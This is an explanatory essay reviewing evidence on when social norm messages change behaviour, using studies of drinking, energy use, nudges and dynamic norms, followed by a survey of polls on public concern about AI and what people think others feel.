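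The same researchers then repeated the trial at 14 sites, but this time the campaigns changed neither students' estimates nor their drinking (DeJong, Schneider and colleagues, 2009). The researchers wondered whether campaigns do worse where there are many bars and liquor stores near campus. Because the estimates did not change, the second trial provides little evidence about what happens when people do correct their beliefs, but it shows that three years of true figures may fail to correct them.

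*Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* compared students in Antwerp, where there was a social norms campaign, with students in Ghent, where there was none. The Antwerp students' estimates of others' drinking became more accurate, but they drank no less. Campo and Cameron (2006), in *Differential Effects of Exposure to Social Norms Campaigns*, found much the same among 393 American students. Most moved their estimates towards the figure in the message, but their attitudes changed only slightly, and not always in the desired direction.

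Posters are also hard to test. *An exploratory cluster randomised trial* (Moore, Williams and colleagues, 2013) covered 50 student halls in Wales. Among students who answered the survey, 80% in the halls with the campaign had seen the posters, but so had 43% in the halls that were not supposed to have them. Little more than half found the messages credible. Only 15% of students answered the survey, so these figures are uncertain.

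In 2015 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 70 studies with 44,958 students in *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own*. The studies covered personal feedback as well as campaigns. Four months or more after the message, students who had received it had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from a starting point of 13.7. The reviewers judged this difference, 0.08 standard deviations, too small to matter in practice.

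Yet 0.9 drinks out of 13.7 is a reduction of nearly 7%, several times the saving that made home energy reports famous. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a power company can add up small savings across millions of homes, while a college wants fewer students in hospital. The evidence on drinking is also weaker, because students reported their own drinking, and those who had just learned that they drank more than others had a reason to report less. Cochrane rated the evidence as low or moderate quality and warned that the true effects could be even smaller.

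### How much the published record exaggerates

Reviews of environmental behaviour have been more favourable than Cochrane's. *A meta-analysis of field-experiments using social norms to promote pro-environmental behaviors* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) combined 91 field experiments, with 227,730 participants in total, and found that norm messages increased such behaviour on average. In 2023 Bergquist and other colleagues combined ten existing meta-analyses, which covered 430 studies. The University of Gothenburg's *Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions* reports that financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked better than telling people facts.

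An average of published studies can be badly wrong if journals prefer positive results. Suppose a message has a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error is then about 0.2, so a positive result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.39. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published effect will be at least 7.8 times the true effect. This can happen without any researcher cheating, and adding more such studies to the average does not help.

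The argument about this became heated in 2022, after a meta-analysis of 447 effects of "nudges" found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented, such as a norm message or a different default option, that leave people free to choose. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the average would have been 0.04 without selective publication. Another team used a different method and got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

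Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that it makes little sense to average the effect of a norm message about towels with that of a change to a pension plan's default option. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues called this an important issue. They had already partly allowed for it in their original letter, writing that "some nudges might be effective" even if the average is not, as quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. An average effect near zero across all nudges therefore does not show how well norm messages work.

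Selective publication is less of a problem when trials are recorded whatever their result. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos gathered 126 such trials, with 23 million participants, from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Only some of these nudges involved norms, but there is no obvious reason why selective publication would affect norm messages differently.

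The newest synthesis is more closely related to this subject, and its results are no more favourable. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, examined attempts to change climate-related behaviour without paying people. After adjusting for publication bias, they found no remaining evidence that such attempts work. František Bartoš is an author of both this analysis and the 2022 letter, so the two are not fully independent, but they still make it unsafe to rely on the favourable averages in earlier reviews.

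Home energy reports clearly save electricity, and the apparent conflict with this finding is mostly due to the units used. At the sites that Allcott and Rogers studied, households used about 31 kWh a day, with a standard deviation of about 15. The 3% saving in the second year was therefore only about 0.06 standard deviations, close to what Maier and colleagues call no evidence for nudging. An effect of 0.43 would mean that a letter made the typical household cut its electricity use by a fifth, which nobody has seen. Measuring an effect of 0.06 reliably takes tens of thousands of households, so trials of that size are the most trustworthy.

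For the flood wall town, this suggests planning for an effect well under 0.1 standard deviations, even if a small study of a similar message found a larger one. With only 1,000 adults, the town could not detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations by comparing residents who got the leaflet with those who did not.

### From light switches to petitions

Schultz and colleagues listed four features of saving electricity that might limit what their results apply to: it is private, people do it repeatedly, it saves them money, and nearly everyone approves of it. Signing a petition against the council differs on all four, because it is public, happens once, brings no money and may annoy a neighbour.

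Electricity savings also add up in a way that political effort may not. If 600,000 homes save an average of 2%, the power company needs 2% less power for those homes, regardless of which ones saved the most. But if the council will act only on 500 signatures, a 2% increase gets the wall repaired only if the campaign is already close to 500. Raising the number from 300 to 306 achieves nothing.

The choice of average matters even more for collective action, because most people take no part in most campaigns. A message modelled closely on a home energy report might read, "You have been to three meetings about the wall. The average resident has been to 0.2." The town's most active resident would take this to mean that she is doing too much, and everyone who stayed at home would take it to mean that they are normal. Electricity companies do not have this problem, because every household uses electricity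 and the average is a reasonable target for the half that use more than average.

Voting is closer to collective action than saving electricity is. Alan Gerber and Todd Rogers tested how messages about turnout affect voting intentions in New Jersey and California, in an experiment listed in J-PAL's *Social Norms and Motivation to Vote in the United States*. Some people heard a message stressing that turnout would be high, and others heard one stressing that it would be low. The Decision Lab's *How social norms increased voting intentions by 7%* reports that the high-turnout message did better, mainly among occasional voters, while frequent voters responded to neither message.

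Gerber and Rogers found that people who were told to expect high turnout were more likely to say they would vote, whereas people in Hong Kong and Germany who came to expect a larger protest were less likely to go. Higher turnout makes a single vote even less likely to decide an election, so people who wanted to be needed should have lost interest. Perhaps voting is more of a duty, which feels stronger when others are fulfilling it. But Gerber and Rogers measured what people said they would do, which they may not have done, while the protest experiments asked afterwards whether people had gone.

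Keane and Nickerson (2017) point out that citing low turnout could discourage people in groups that rarely vote. Before the 2008 presidential election, the organisation Voto Latino ran an experiment with young Latinos in Colorado that used information about their group's turnout. A message that only 20% of Latinos under 35 voted in the previous election may be meant to encourage them to do better, but they can also take it to mean that "people like me don't vote".

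The energy reports offer a lesson about timing that a campaign could test cheaply. If people respond to a leaflet as they did to their first energy reports, they will be most willing to act a week or two after it arrives, so the petition should go round then.

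## The conditions under which norm information works

Norm information led more Saudi wives to apply for jobs, did not increase support for climate policy across 63 countries, and kept some Hong Kong students away from a march. Seven conditions plausibly explain much of this variation. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments and others hardly at all, so campaigners have more reason to rely on some than on others.

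### A real majority that people underestimate

A true figure for what others think or do can only correct an error that people make. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers in which researchers asked people what others think, do or are like. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, most respondents guessed correctly for only a fifth of the beliefs in the review.

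The errors also tend to lean in one direction. In almost half the cases, people who erred in the more common direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by more than 2.5 to 1, and the two groups were balanced in only about a tenth of cases. Telling people the true figure changes a group's average belief only if the errors lean in one direction, and the Hong Kong students' errors did not.

Respondents were no more accurate when the truth lay near the middle of the scale. If their errors came mostly from hedging towards 50%, they would have been more accurate there, so this is further evidence that people misread one another. But researchers may prefer to publish on topics where people are wrong. Bursztyn and Yang also note that on a sensitive subject, such as social distancing during the pandemic, people's guesses about others may be more accurate than what they say about themselves.

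It is less certain that a correction works better when the gap between perceived and actual norms is larger. Powdthavee and Geiger write that corrections tend to work best where gaps are large, but one of the works they cite for this, Bursztyn and Yang's review, does not compare large gaps with small ones. The claim is hard to test because researchers cannot randomly assign how wrong people are about the norm.

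### A figure that does not advertise inaction

A campaigner who complains that only ten of the town's 1,000 adults have signed the flood wall petition also tells readers that not signing is normal. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of) partly because the two can conflict in this way.

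The best-known test took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where officials used signs to lament the theft of 14 tons of fossilised wood a year. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) laid 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put up one of four signs at the entrance, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. They repeated this over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors.

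| Message on the sign | Pieces missing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have taken wood | 19 of 240 | 7.9% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.0% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.3% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 5 of 300 | 1.7% |

The sign about past theft did worst, but the evidence that it encouraged theft is weak. Cialdini and colleagues report no results for a path without a sign, so we can't tell whether this sign was worse than having none. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Only 55 pieces disappeared, and the tests treated each as a separate decision, although one family could have taken several. The sign that clearly worked best was also a request from the park rather than a statement about what most people approve of.

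Granato and Mugge (2025), in *Leveraging social norms for sustainable behaviour*, found the opposite in two laboratory experiments on cheap fashion. Participants who learned that buying too many clothes was common and increasing bought fewer items than participants who saw other combinations of messages. Granato and Mugge think these participants wanted to make up for other people's conduct. Similarly, the Hong Kong students marched more after learning that fewer others planned to.

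Leaving out news of inaction is a sensible precaution when a campaigner doesn't know whether a town has more conditional cooperators or more people who want to be needed, but the Petrified Forest experiment doesn't show that it is always the right choice.

### A rising trend when few people act yet

Often most people are worried about a risk but few act on it, so campaigners cannot truthfully say that a majority is acting. They may still be able to say truthfully that more people are starting to act. Psychologists call this kind of trend a dynamic norm and the current level of behavior a static norm. Hearing about a trend might lead people to act because they conform early to what they expect to become normal, or because they infer that others have found good reasons to change.

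Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton introduced the idea of dynamic norms in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017). In one experiment, some customers queuing at a Stanford café read that 30% of Americans try to eat less meat, while others read that 30% have started trying to in the past five years. According to Stanford News (2017), 34% of those who read about the change ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read about the current level and 21% of those who read about something unrelated. Part of the difference between the first two groups may therefore have arisen because the message about the current level put people off.

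In another of their experiments, on laundry during a drought, they randomly assigned three student buildings to three conditions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*. Residents of the building whose signs described a change in habits ran fewer loads, but because each condition had only one building, anything else that happened there could have caused the difference.

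Later trials have been disappointing. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024), in *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, showed 1,294 British participants messages about eating less meat and found that a trend worked no better than a static figure, either immediately or a week later. Adding a graph made the trend message somewhat more effective at first, but did not improve the change over the following week.

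*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a researcher's survey of such trials up to April 2026, lists four field experiments that Sparkman ran with other colleagues on restaurant and online menus. Vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in three of them, though not all of these increases were statistically significant, and fell by 3.7 points in the fourth. A trial in German burger restaurants found a rise of about one point, while vegetarian purchases fell in British university cafeterias that displayed trend messages. One would expect small increases and decreases like these if the messages did nothing and sales varied by chance.

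The largest synthesis, *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), is slightly more favourable. It combined 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found correlations of 0.03 to 0.10, or roughly 0.06 to 0.2 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they described change over a short period, and when they combined what people do with what people approve of. A flood wall campaign could do both by reporting that 60 residents signed this month, up from ten last month, and that most of the town wants the repair. But a new campaign has no trend to report, and after a slow month the trend would be unfavourable.

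### A reference group the recipient belongs to

People are likely to care more about the conduct of others like themselves, and the classic evidence is a study of towel reuse in hotels. In *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008), Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius varied the cards that asked guests to reuse their towels. About 35% of guests did so after reading an ordinary environmental appeal, compared with 44% of those who read that most guests reuse towels.

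A second experiment varied the group described on the card. Compliance was 49% for guests who had stayed in the same room, 44% for guests of the hotel, 44% for citizens, 41% for people of the same sex and 37% for the environmental appeal.

Hardly anyone identifies with the previous occupants of a hotel room, and when asked, people rated that group as less important to them than their sex or citizenship. If the result is real, sharing someone's immediate situation matters more than sharing an identity. But chance could easily produce the five-point difference between the room and hotel cards, because the experiment had 1,595 observations, or about 320 per card if the groups were equal.

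Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter repeated the study in two German hotels in 2014. Messages about other guests did no better than the environmental appeal, and the same-room message had no special advantage. Two years later, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Tahira Jamil and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers combined seven towel experiments and found that the data were about 37 times more likely if norm messages had some effect than if they had none. This supports telling guests that other guests reuse their towels, but not adding that those guests stayed in the same room.

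Research on trend messages gives no more support for referring to narrow groups. Sparkman told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that people respond more to those they see as similar, so a message about "most people under 30" might work better with young people than one about "most people". But Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues found that messages about general groups worked better than messages about specific ones. The studies they compared also differed in other ways, so this doesn't settle the question either.

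Research on political parties gives the strongest reason to choose carefully which group's norms to report. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave American students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. Students who saw no party labels judged the proposal by its content, while those who learned their party's position sided with the party, even when the content contradicted their usual views. However, Cohen described the position of politicians, and people may be influenced more by their leaders' views than by the percentage of ordinary members who hold a view.

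This condition can also conflict with the first. Bursztyn and Yang could compare people's perceptions of their own group and the other side in eight papers, mostly about American politics, and found that people judged their own group more accurately. People may therefore give more weight to a figure about their own party, but the figure may correct a smaller error. It can even backfire where members overestimate agreement, as Republicans who accepted climate change did.

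### A number that people notice and believe

People have to take in a figure before they can believe it. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes a trial in which Elif Naz Çoker and two colleagues put up banners, posters and floor stickers in workplace cafeterias for eight weeks, then interviewed 155 customers. Only 67 remembered seeing the materials, and three could correctly recall the message.

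People who do take in a figure usually treat it as one piece of evidence among several. A simple rule is

new estimate = old estimate + trust × (stated figure − old estimate)

where trust runs from 0 to 1. A resident who thinks 40% of the town is worried reads that 70% are. If her trust is 0.5, her new estimate is 55%. If she will sign the petition only once she thinks at least half the town is worried, any trust above a third is enough.

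Bursztyn and Yang found that people corrected at least half of their misperception in about 40% of the studies that measured the change, and did not overcorrect in any of them.

Some audiences don't believe the figure a campaign gives them. Lindsey Polonec, Ann Marie Major and L. Erwin Atwood (2006) surveyed 277 American students about a campus slogan which claimed that most students have no more than four drinks when they party. Nearly three-quarters did not believe it. More than half reported having five or more drinks at a sitting themselves, so many of those who doubted the slogan had good reason to. If a campaign takes its figure from a different group, or from a question worded to give a favorable result, people who know the place may notice the problem before the campaigners do.

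Stories may be more convincing than percentages. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, only six studies tried to correct beliefs with narratives, training or direct experience, but they produced three of the five largest changes in belief. These methods did especially well when researchers waited before asking people about their beliefs, perhaps because people remember a story longer than a number. The studies differed in too many other ways to be sure that the method explains the larger changes.

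There is even less evidence on messengers. None of the climate experiments described earlier compared them, so the flood wall campaigners can't learn from those experiments whether residents would be more likely to believe the engineer, the mayor or a neighbour. The campaigners could, at little expense, ask 30 residents whom they would believe.

### Knowledge that everyone shares

A resident may believe the figure and still stay at home, because she doesn't know whether anyone else has seen it. Suppose two worried neighbours, Ana and Ben, would each confront the mayor, but only together. Going together is worth 10 to each of them, and going alone costs 15. If Ana thinks that Ben will go with probability p, her expected payoff from going is

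10p − 15(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 60%.

The campaigners post each of them a letter saying that the other is worried. Ana now knows that Ben is worried, but she doesn't know whether he has read his letter. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he has, she stays at home. Even if she then hears that he has read it, Ben may doubt that she has read hers, in which case he will stay at home, and so will she. If the engineer instead reads out both names at a meeting where Ana and Ben can see each other, they have common knowledge, which means that each knows the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

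Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies exist largely to create this kind of knowledge. He applies the same reasoning to Super Bowl advertising. A new type of computer is worth more to a buyer if other people buy it too, so its maker benefits from advertising to viewers who all know that everyone else is watching.

The closest field test is Eric Arias's *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019), which used a radio drama about violence against women in a small Mexican community. Some residents received the programme privately on a CD. Others heard it in public, at a community meeting or through a local broadcast that hills blocked from part of the town. Private listening had no detectable effect, but public listening reduced acceptance of violence and made people think their neighbours accepted it less. It also made them more pessimistic about whether violence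 would decline.

Arias's result is encouraging for public announcements, but it comes from one community and tested a drama rather than a true figure for what other people think. It may also partly reflect people listening differently at a meeting or discussing the programme on the way home. The climate experiments described earlier showed each participant the figure privately on a screen, so they may understate the effect of a whole town learning it together.

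Publicity helps most when people want to act together, as Ana and Ben do. When one person's action makes another's less necessary, a resident who knows that the whole town has heard the news may be even more confident that somebody else will act.

### An action within reach before the effect fades

Bursztyn and Yang compared effects on behaviour across studies with a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed course among those who would not otherwise have acted. If everyone in one group sees the message and nobody in the other does,

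persuasion rate = (share acting with the message − share acting without it) / (1 − share acting without it)

For the job-matching service in Riyadh, that is (0.32 − 0.23) / 0.77, or about 12%.

About a third of the studies had rates above 10%, but in the vast majority of those, researchers measured behaviour right after the message. In many of the studies where they waited, the effects were close to zero. For example, a study of beliefs about immigrants had a rate of 23% immediately, while one of Italian voters had a rate of 0.4% after more than a week. The delayed studies were also more often about politics, so either the delay or the subject could explain the difference. Both explanations are discouraging for a flood wall campaign, which is political and takes months.

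Few studies follow the same people over time, and their results conflict. Aldoh and colleagues describe two experiments in which Sparkman and others tested articles about the growing number of people who eat less meat. In the first, readers reported eating less meat for five months. In the second, which used a representative American sample, the articles had no lasting effect overall, although they seemed to work among people who resembled the first experiment's participants, who were younger, more liberal and better educated.

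The Saudi correction still had an effect months later. Its persuasion rate for wives' job applications was about 11%, nearly as high as for sign-ups on the first day. This is probably because once the men had signed up, the service could contact their wives even if the men forgot the corrected figure.

A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones used fear instead of norms, and varied how easy it was to act. They gave Yale students leaflets urging them to get a tetanus injection. They also gave some students a map showing the health centre and asked them to plan when they would go. About 28% of those students got the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only the leaflet. The groups were small, and the students already knew where the health centre was, but the difference is far larger than the effects of most norm messages. A useful test would compare a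 flood wall leaflet that has the petition attached with one that doesn't.

### What a message cannot supply

Even a message that meets every condition is designed to correct each resident's mistaken estimate of the norm separately. Deborah Prentice, who ran the Princeton drinking studies with Dale Miller, questions this approach in *Engineering social change using social norms* (2020), written with Elizabeth Levy Paluck. They argue that designers of norm campaigns should learn from research on collective action. In a movement, people learn what others think by working with them. They see who turns up and can ask an absent neighbour why she didn't come.

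Paluck had already tested something closer to this with Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow, in *Changing climates of conflict* (2016). They randomly chose half of 56 New Jersey middle schools and invited a small group of students in each to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict, in ways the students designed themselves. Over the year, disciplinary reports of conflict fell by about 30% compared with the other schools. The programme worked better where the group included more of the students others spent time with.

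The students repeatedly saw people they knew act in public, and they could easily join in. Because the experiment met several conditions at once, it can't show which of them mattered. It also required adults to hold regular meetings for months, whereas a leaflet takes an afternoon. A campaign that can only manage a leaflet should expect a smaller effect.

### A checklist for any proposed message

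If the answer to the first question is no, a better leaflet will not help.

1. Has anyone measured both the true share and people's guesses, in the same group and with the same question, and is the gap bigger than hedging would produce?
2. If readers copied exactly what the message describes, would the risk shrink?
3. If only a minority acts so far, do records show that it is growing?
4. Do recipients count themselves as part of the group, and would its true figure please them?
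5. Can people who saw a draft yesterday repeat the number today, and do they believe it?
6. Will recipients know that others have received the message too, and does the action go better with company?
7. What can a recipient do about the risk within five minutes of reading?

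## How worried the public is about AI, and what people think others feel

Pollsters have often measured how many people are worried about artificial intelligence (AI), but hardly anyone seems to have measured how common people think that worry is.

### How many people are concerned

Anyone can sign up for many of the online panels that pollsters use, and the results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys, all with random samples.

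In all five surveys, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. More than five people were concerned for each one who was excited, compared with about two in 2021, when Pew first asked the question in slightly different words. In October 2026, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. Seventeen percent called it extremely bad and 2% extremely good.

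In September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 86% wanted the law to hold AI companies to independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down.

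Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

Different pollsters find similar majorities saying that AI is developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. In a Fox News poll early in the year, 6 in 10 registered voters said much the same about the use of AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports the newest figure, 64%, from an October poll by the Associated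 Press and the research organisation NORC. Only 2% of people in the Pew and YouGov polls, and 6% in the Fox News poll, thought AI was moving too slowly.

Unfamiliarity with AI explains little of this. In the detailed results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, and 23% expected a positive one. Among people under 30, 53% expected a negative impact and 9% a positive one. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest drop among young adults.

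### Outside the United States

Britain looks similar. YouGov surveyed British adults in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with an effective sample of 2,774. Sixty-nine percent were concerned about the future of AI, 19% were excited, and 65% thought it was developing too fast.

In the same survey, 85% said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Neither answer quite fit people who think existing laws are good enough, so the 85% probably includes some who only wanted to reject self-regulation. The report also gives strategic advice to people who want AI policy to change, so it would be good to look for independent figures.

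An older official survey suggests less concern. In 2023 the Office for National Statistics asked people in Britain to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% thought the risks were greater, while 57% thought the benefits were greater or that the two balanced. People may have become more negative about AI in the two years between the surveys, but the questions also differed. The 2023 survey let people answer that the risks and benefits were balanced, and it is much easier to agree that you are "concerned" than that "the risks outweigh the benefits".

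People in different countries also want different things from AI rules. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, asked what regulation should protect. The environment was a central answer in Brazil, while people in Denmark and the Netherlands put their relationships with others ahead of it. Technological innovation featured most in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Figures for "concern about AI" could therefore reflect quite different worries in different countries, so campaigners in Brazil or Denmark should not rely on American ones.

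### How far the wording moves the answer

Americans were more negative than positive about AI in all five surveys Roser chose, but his title's claim that this is true "no matter how you ask" is too broad. Optimists were slightly ahead on one question in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. The table compares that question with others from 2026.

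| Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? (Pew) | 52% | 9% |
| Will AI's impact on the country over ten years be negative or positive? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% | 17% |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% | 34% |
| If AI became more intelligent than humans, would it be mostly harmful or beneficial? (Blue Rose Research) | 69% | 17% |
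| Pessimistic or optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society? (Blue Rose Research) | 39% | 18% |
| Pessimistic or optimistic about AI's future development? (Blue Rose Research) | 41% | 44% |

Some of the variation comes from whether a survey offered a middle answer. About a third of people chose it in the Pew and Annenberg surveys. Quinnipiac's question offered no middle answer, and its share of positive responses was nearly four times Pew's.

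The last two rows are harder to explain, since the same firm asked both questions and the share of optimists was still 44% on one and 18% on the other. Part of the difference is that 29% of people were unsure about the impact on society. People can also reasonably expect AI to develop very well and dread what that will do to society. Blue Rose used web panels, so the individual percentages are less reliable than Pew's, but the panels should have affected both questions in much the same way.

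The claim that most Americans are worried about AI is therefore true for some of these questions and false for others. Campaigners who quote a percentage need to include the question, or readers will interpret the number according to their own idea of worry.

Quinnipiac's 73% should be read with the same care. The pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Few people can be certain that this could never happen, and answering "somewhat concerned" commits them to little. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most participants were optimistic about AI and tended to disagree with extreme negative views. Both findings can be right, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a possible disaster and still reject the idea that it is coming. The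 38% who said "very concerned" are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously.

### How deep the concern goes

People can be concerned about AI and still consider many other issues more important. Blue Rose ranked 39 issues by how important Americans thought they were, and AI came 29th, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. AI may well have climbed since, because the newest survey in the firm's report dates from March 2026, and Quinnipiac's September poll followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents.

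Another way to measure the depth of public worry about AI is to ask about danger without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or something similar as having named AI.

| Survey | Named AI |
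|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| 2026 | 24% |

The latest figure comes from about 300 participants and has a margin of error of about five points, so the rise since 2024 is probably not just chance. The level is less certain, because the participants came from Prolific and the Observatory itself calls the method rough, since some people did not take the questions seriously.

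The 24% and 73% figures come from questions that measure different things. Someone who is very concerned about AI might still fill the list with nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. The 24% are people who linked AI with extinction without being prompted. They are the most likely to raise the subject with a neighbour, and there are only about a third as many of them as the 73% figure would suggest.

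AI researchers show a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 and asked for their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

That is fair as a statement about priorities, but the 3% depends on how the team sorted the answers. They separately counted worries about "alignment and control" (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3% gives at most 12%, which would put loss of control at or near the top of the list. Researchers who name another concern first may also still take the danger seriously. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language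 processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### Jobs and loss of control

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

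Jobs are a more familiar worry, though people worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In March 2026, 79% of Americans told Blue Rose they were concerned that young people would have fewer job openings because of AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate entire industries faster than new ones appeared. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their own job or hours. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, also found that people worried more about employment in general than about their own livelihoods.

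In Blue Rose's poll, more people were concerned about a family member losing a job to AI than about a family member losing a job within a year for any reason (52%). These answers are inconsistent, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. The words "artificial intelligence" seem to have alarmed some people who were not otherwise worried about work, so a few points of the concern in any AI poll may be a reaction to the name.

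*UK Compass* separates how likely people think a harm is from how much it worries them. The British public rated the loss of privacy and of low-paying jobs high on both. They also feared AI's involvement in biological weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, but thought these dangers less likely. That may be why, in the message tests of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), warnings about jobs and children moved people more than warnings about extinction.

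Large majorities want safety rules for AI and slower development. The evidence of public concern about losing control of AI is weaker, because many people worry about it when a pollster brings it up, but far fewer think of it unprompted.

### What people think others feel

No known survey asks people how worried they are about AI, or whether they want it regulated, and also asks how many others they think agree, so the perception gap for concern about AI has apparently not been measured. The gap could be negative, close to zero, or positive, as it is for willingness to pay to fight global warming.

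The closest study is *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, published in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology* in June 2026. It reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. In all four, people underestimated how positive others' attitudes towards AI were. This made them less willing to adopt AI themselves, partly because they saw more risk in it and partly because they expected less from using it.

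The effects on willingness were medium-sized, which would be remarkable for a social norm. The true effects are probably smaller, because published effects from studies of around 250 people tend to be too large, as the dispute over nudges showed. The direction in which people misjudged others' concern is more important, because it suggests that telling them the true figures would not spread concern.

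Suppose Americans guess, on average, that 85% of the country is concerned about AI threatening human survival. A campaigner who announces that the figure is 73% would be telling them that fewer people share their worry than they thought. If other people's calm also makes AI look less risky, as the study suggests, some readers will become less concerned. The study recommends correcting such overestimates to promote acceptance of AI, which is the opposite of what the campaigner wants.

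But people who underestimate others' positive attitudes toward AI don't necessarily overestimate their concern, because someone can hold both. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 60 like using AI and 70 worry about where it is heading. At least 30 must do both. A resident who guesses that 40 like it and 50 are worried has underestimated both enthusiasm and concern, but the study would have detected only the first mistake. Mixed feelings are common in practice, since more than a third of Americans gave Pew the middle answer.

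Willingness to adopt AI is also a personal matter. An employee may avoid a chatbot because she wrongly thinks her colleagues will call her lazy. We can infer little from this about whether she misjudges how many of them want the government to test AI systems before release.

Some evidence points the other way. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI tools for communication more often than they would themselves. If people also read use as approval, they will underestimate how uneasy others are about AI, much as they infer from their neighbours' driving that nobody minds about the climate. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 17% expected it to have a positive impact on the country, so use is a poor guide to approval.

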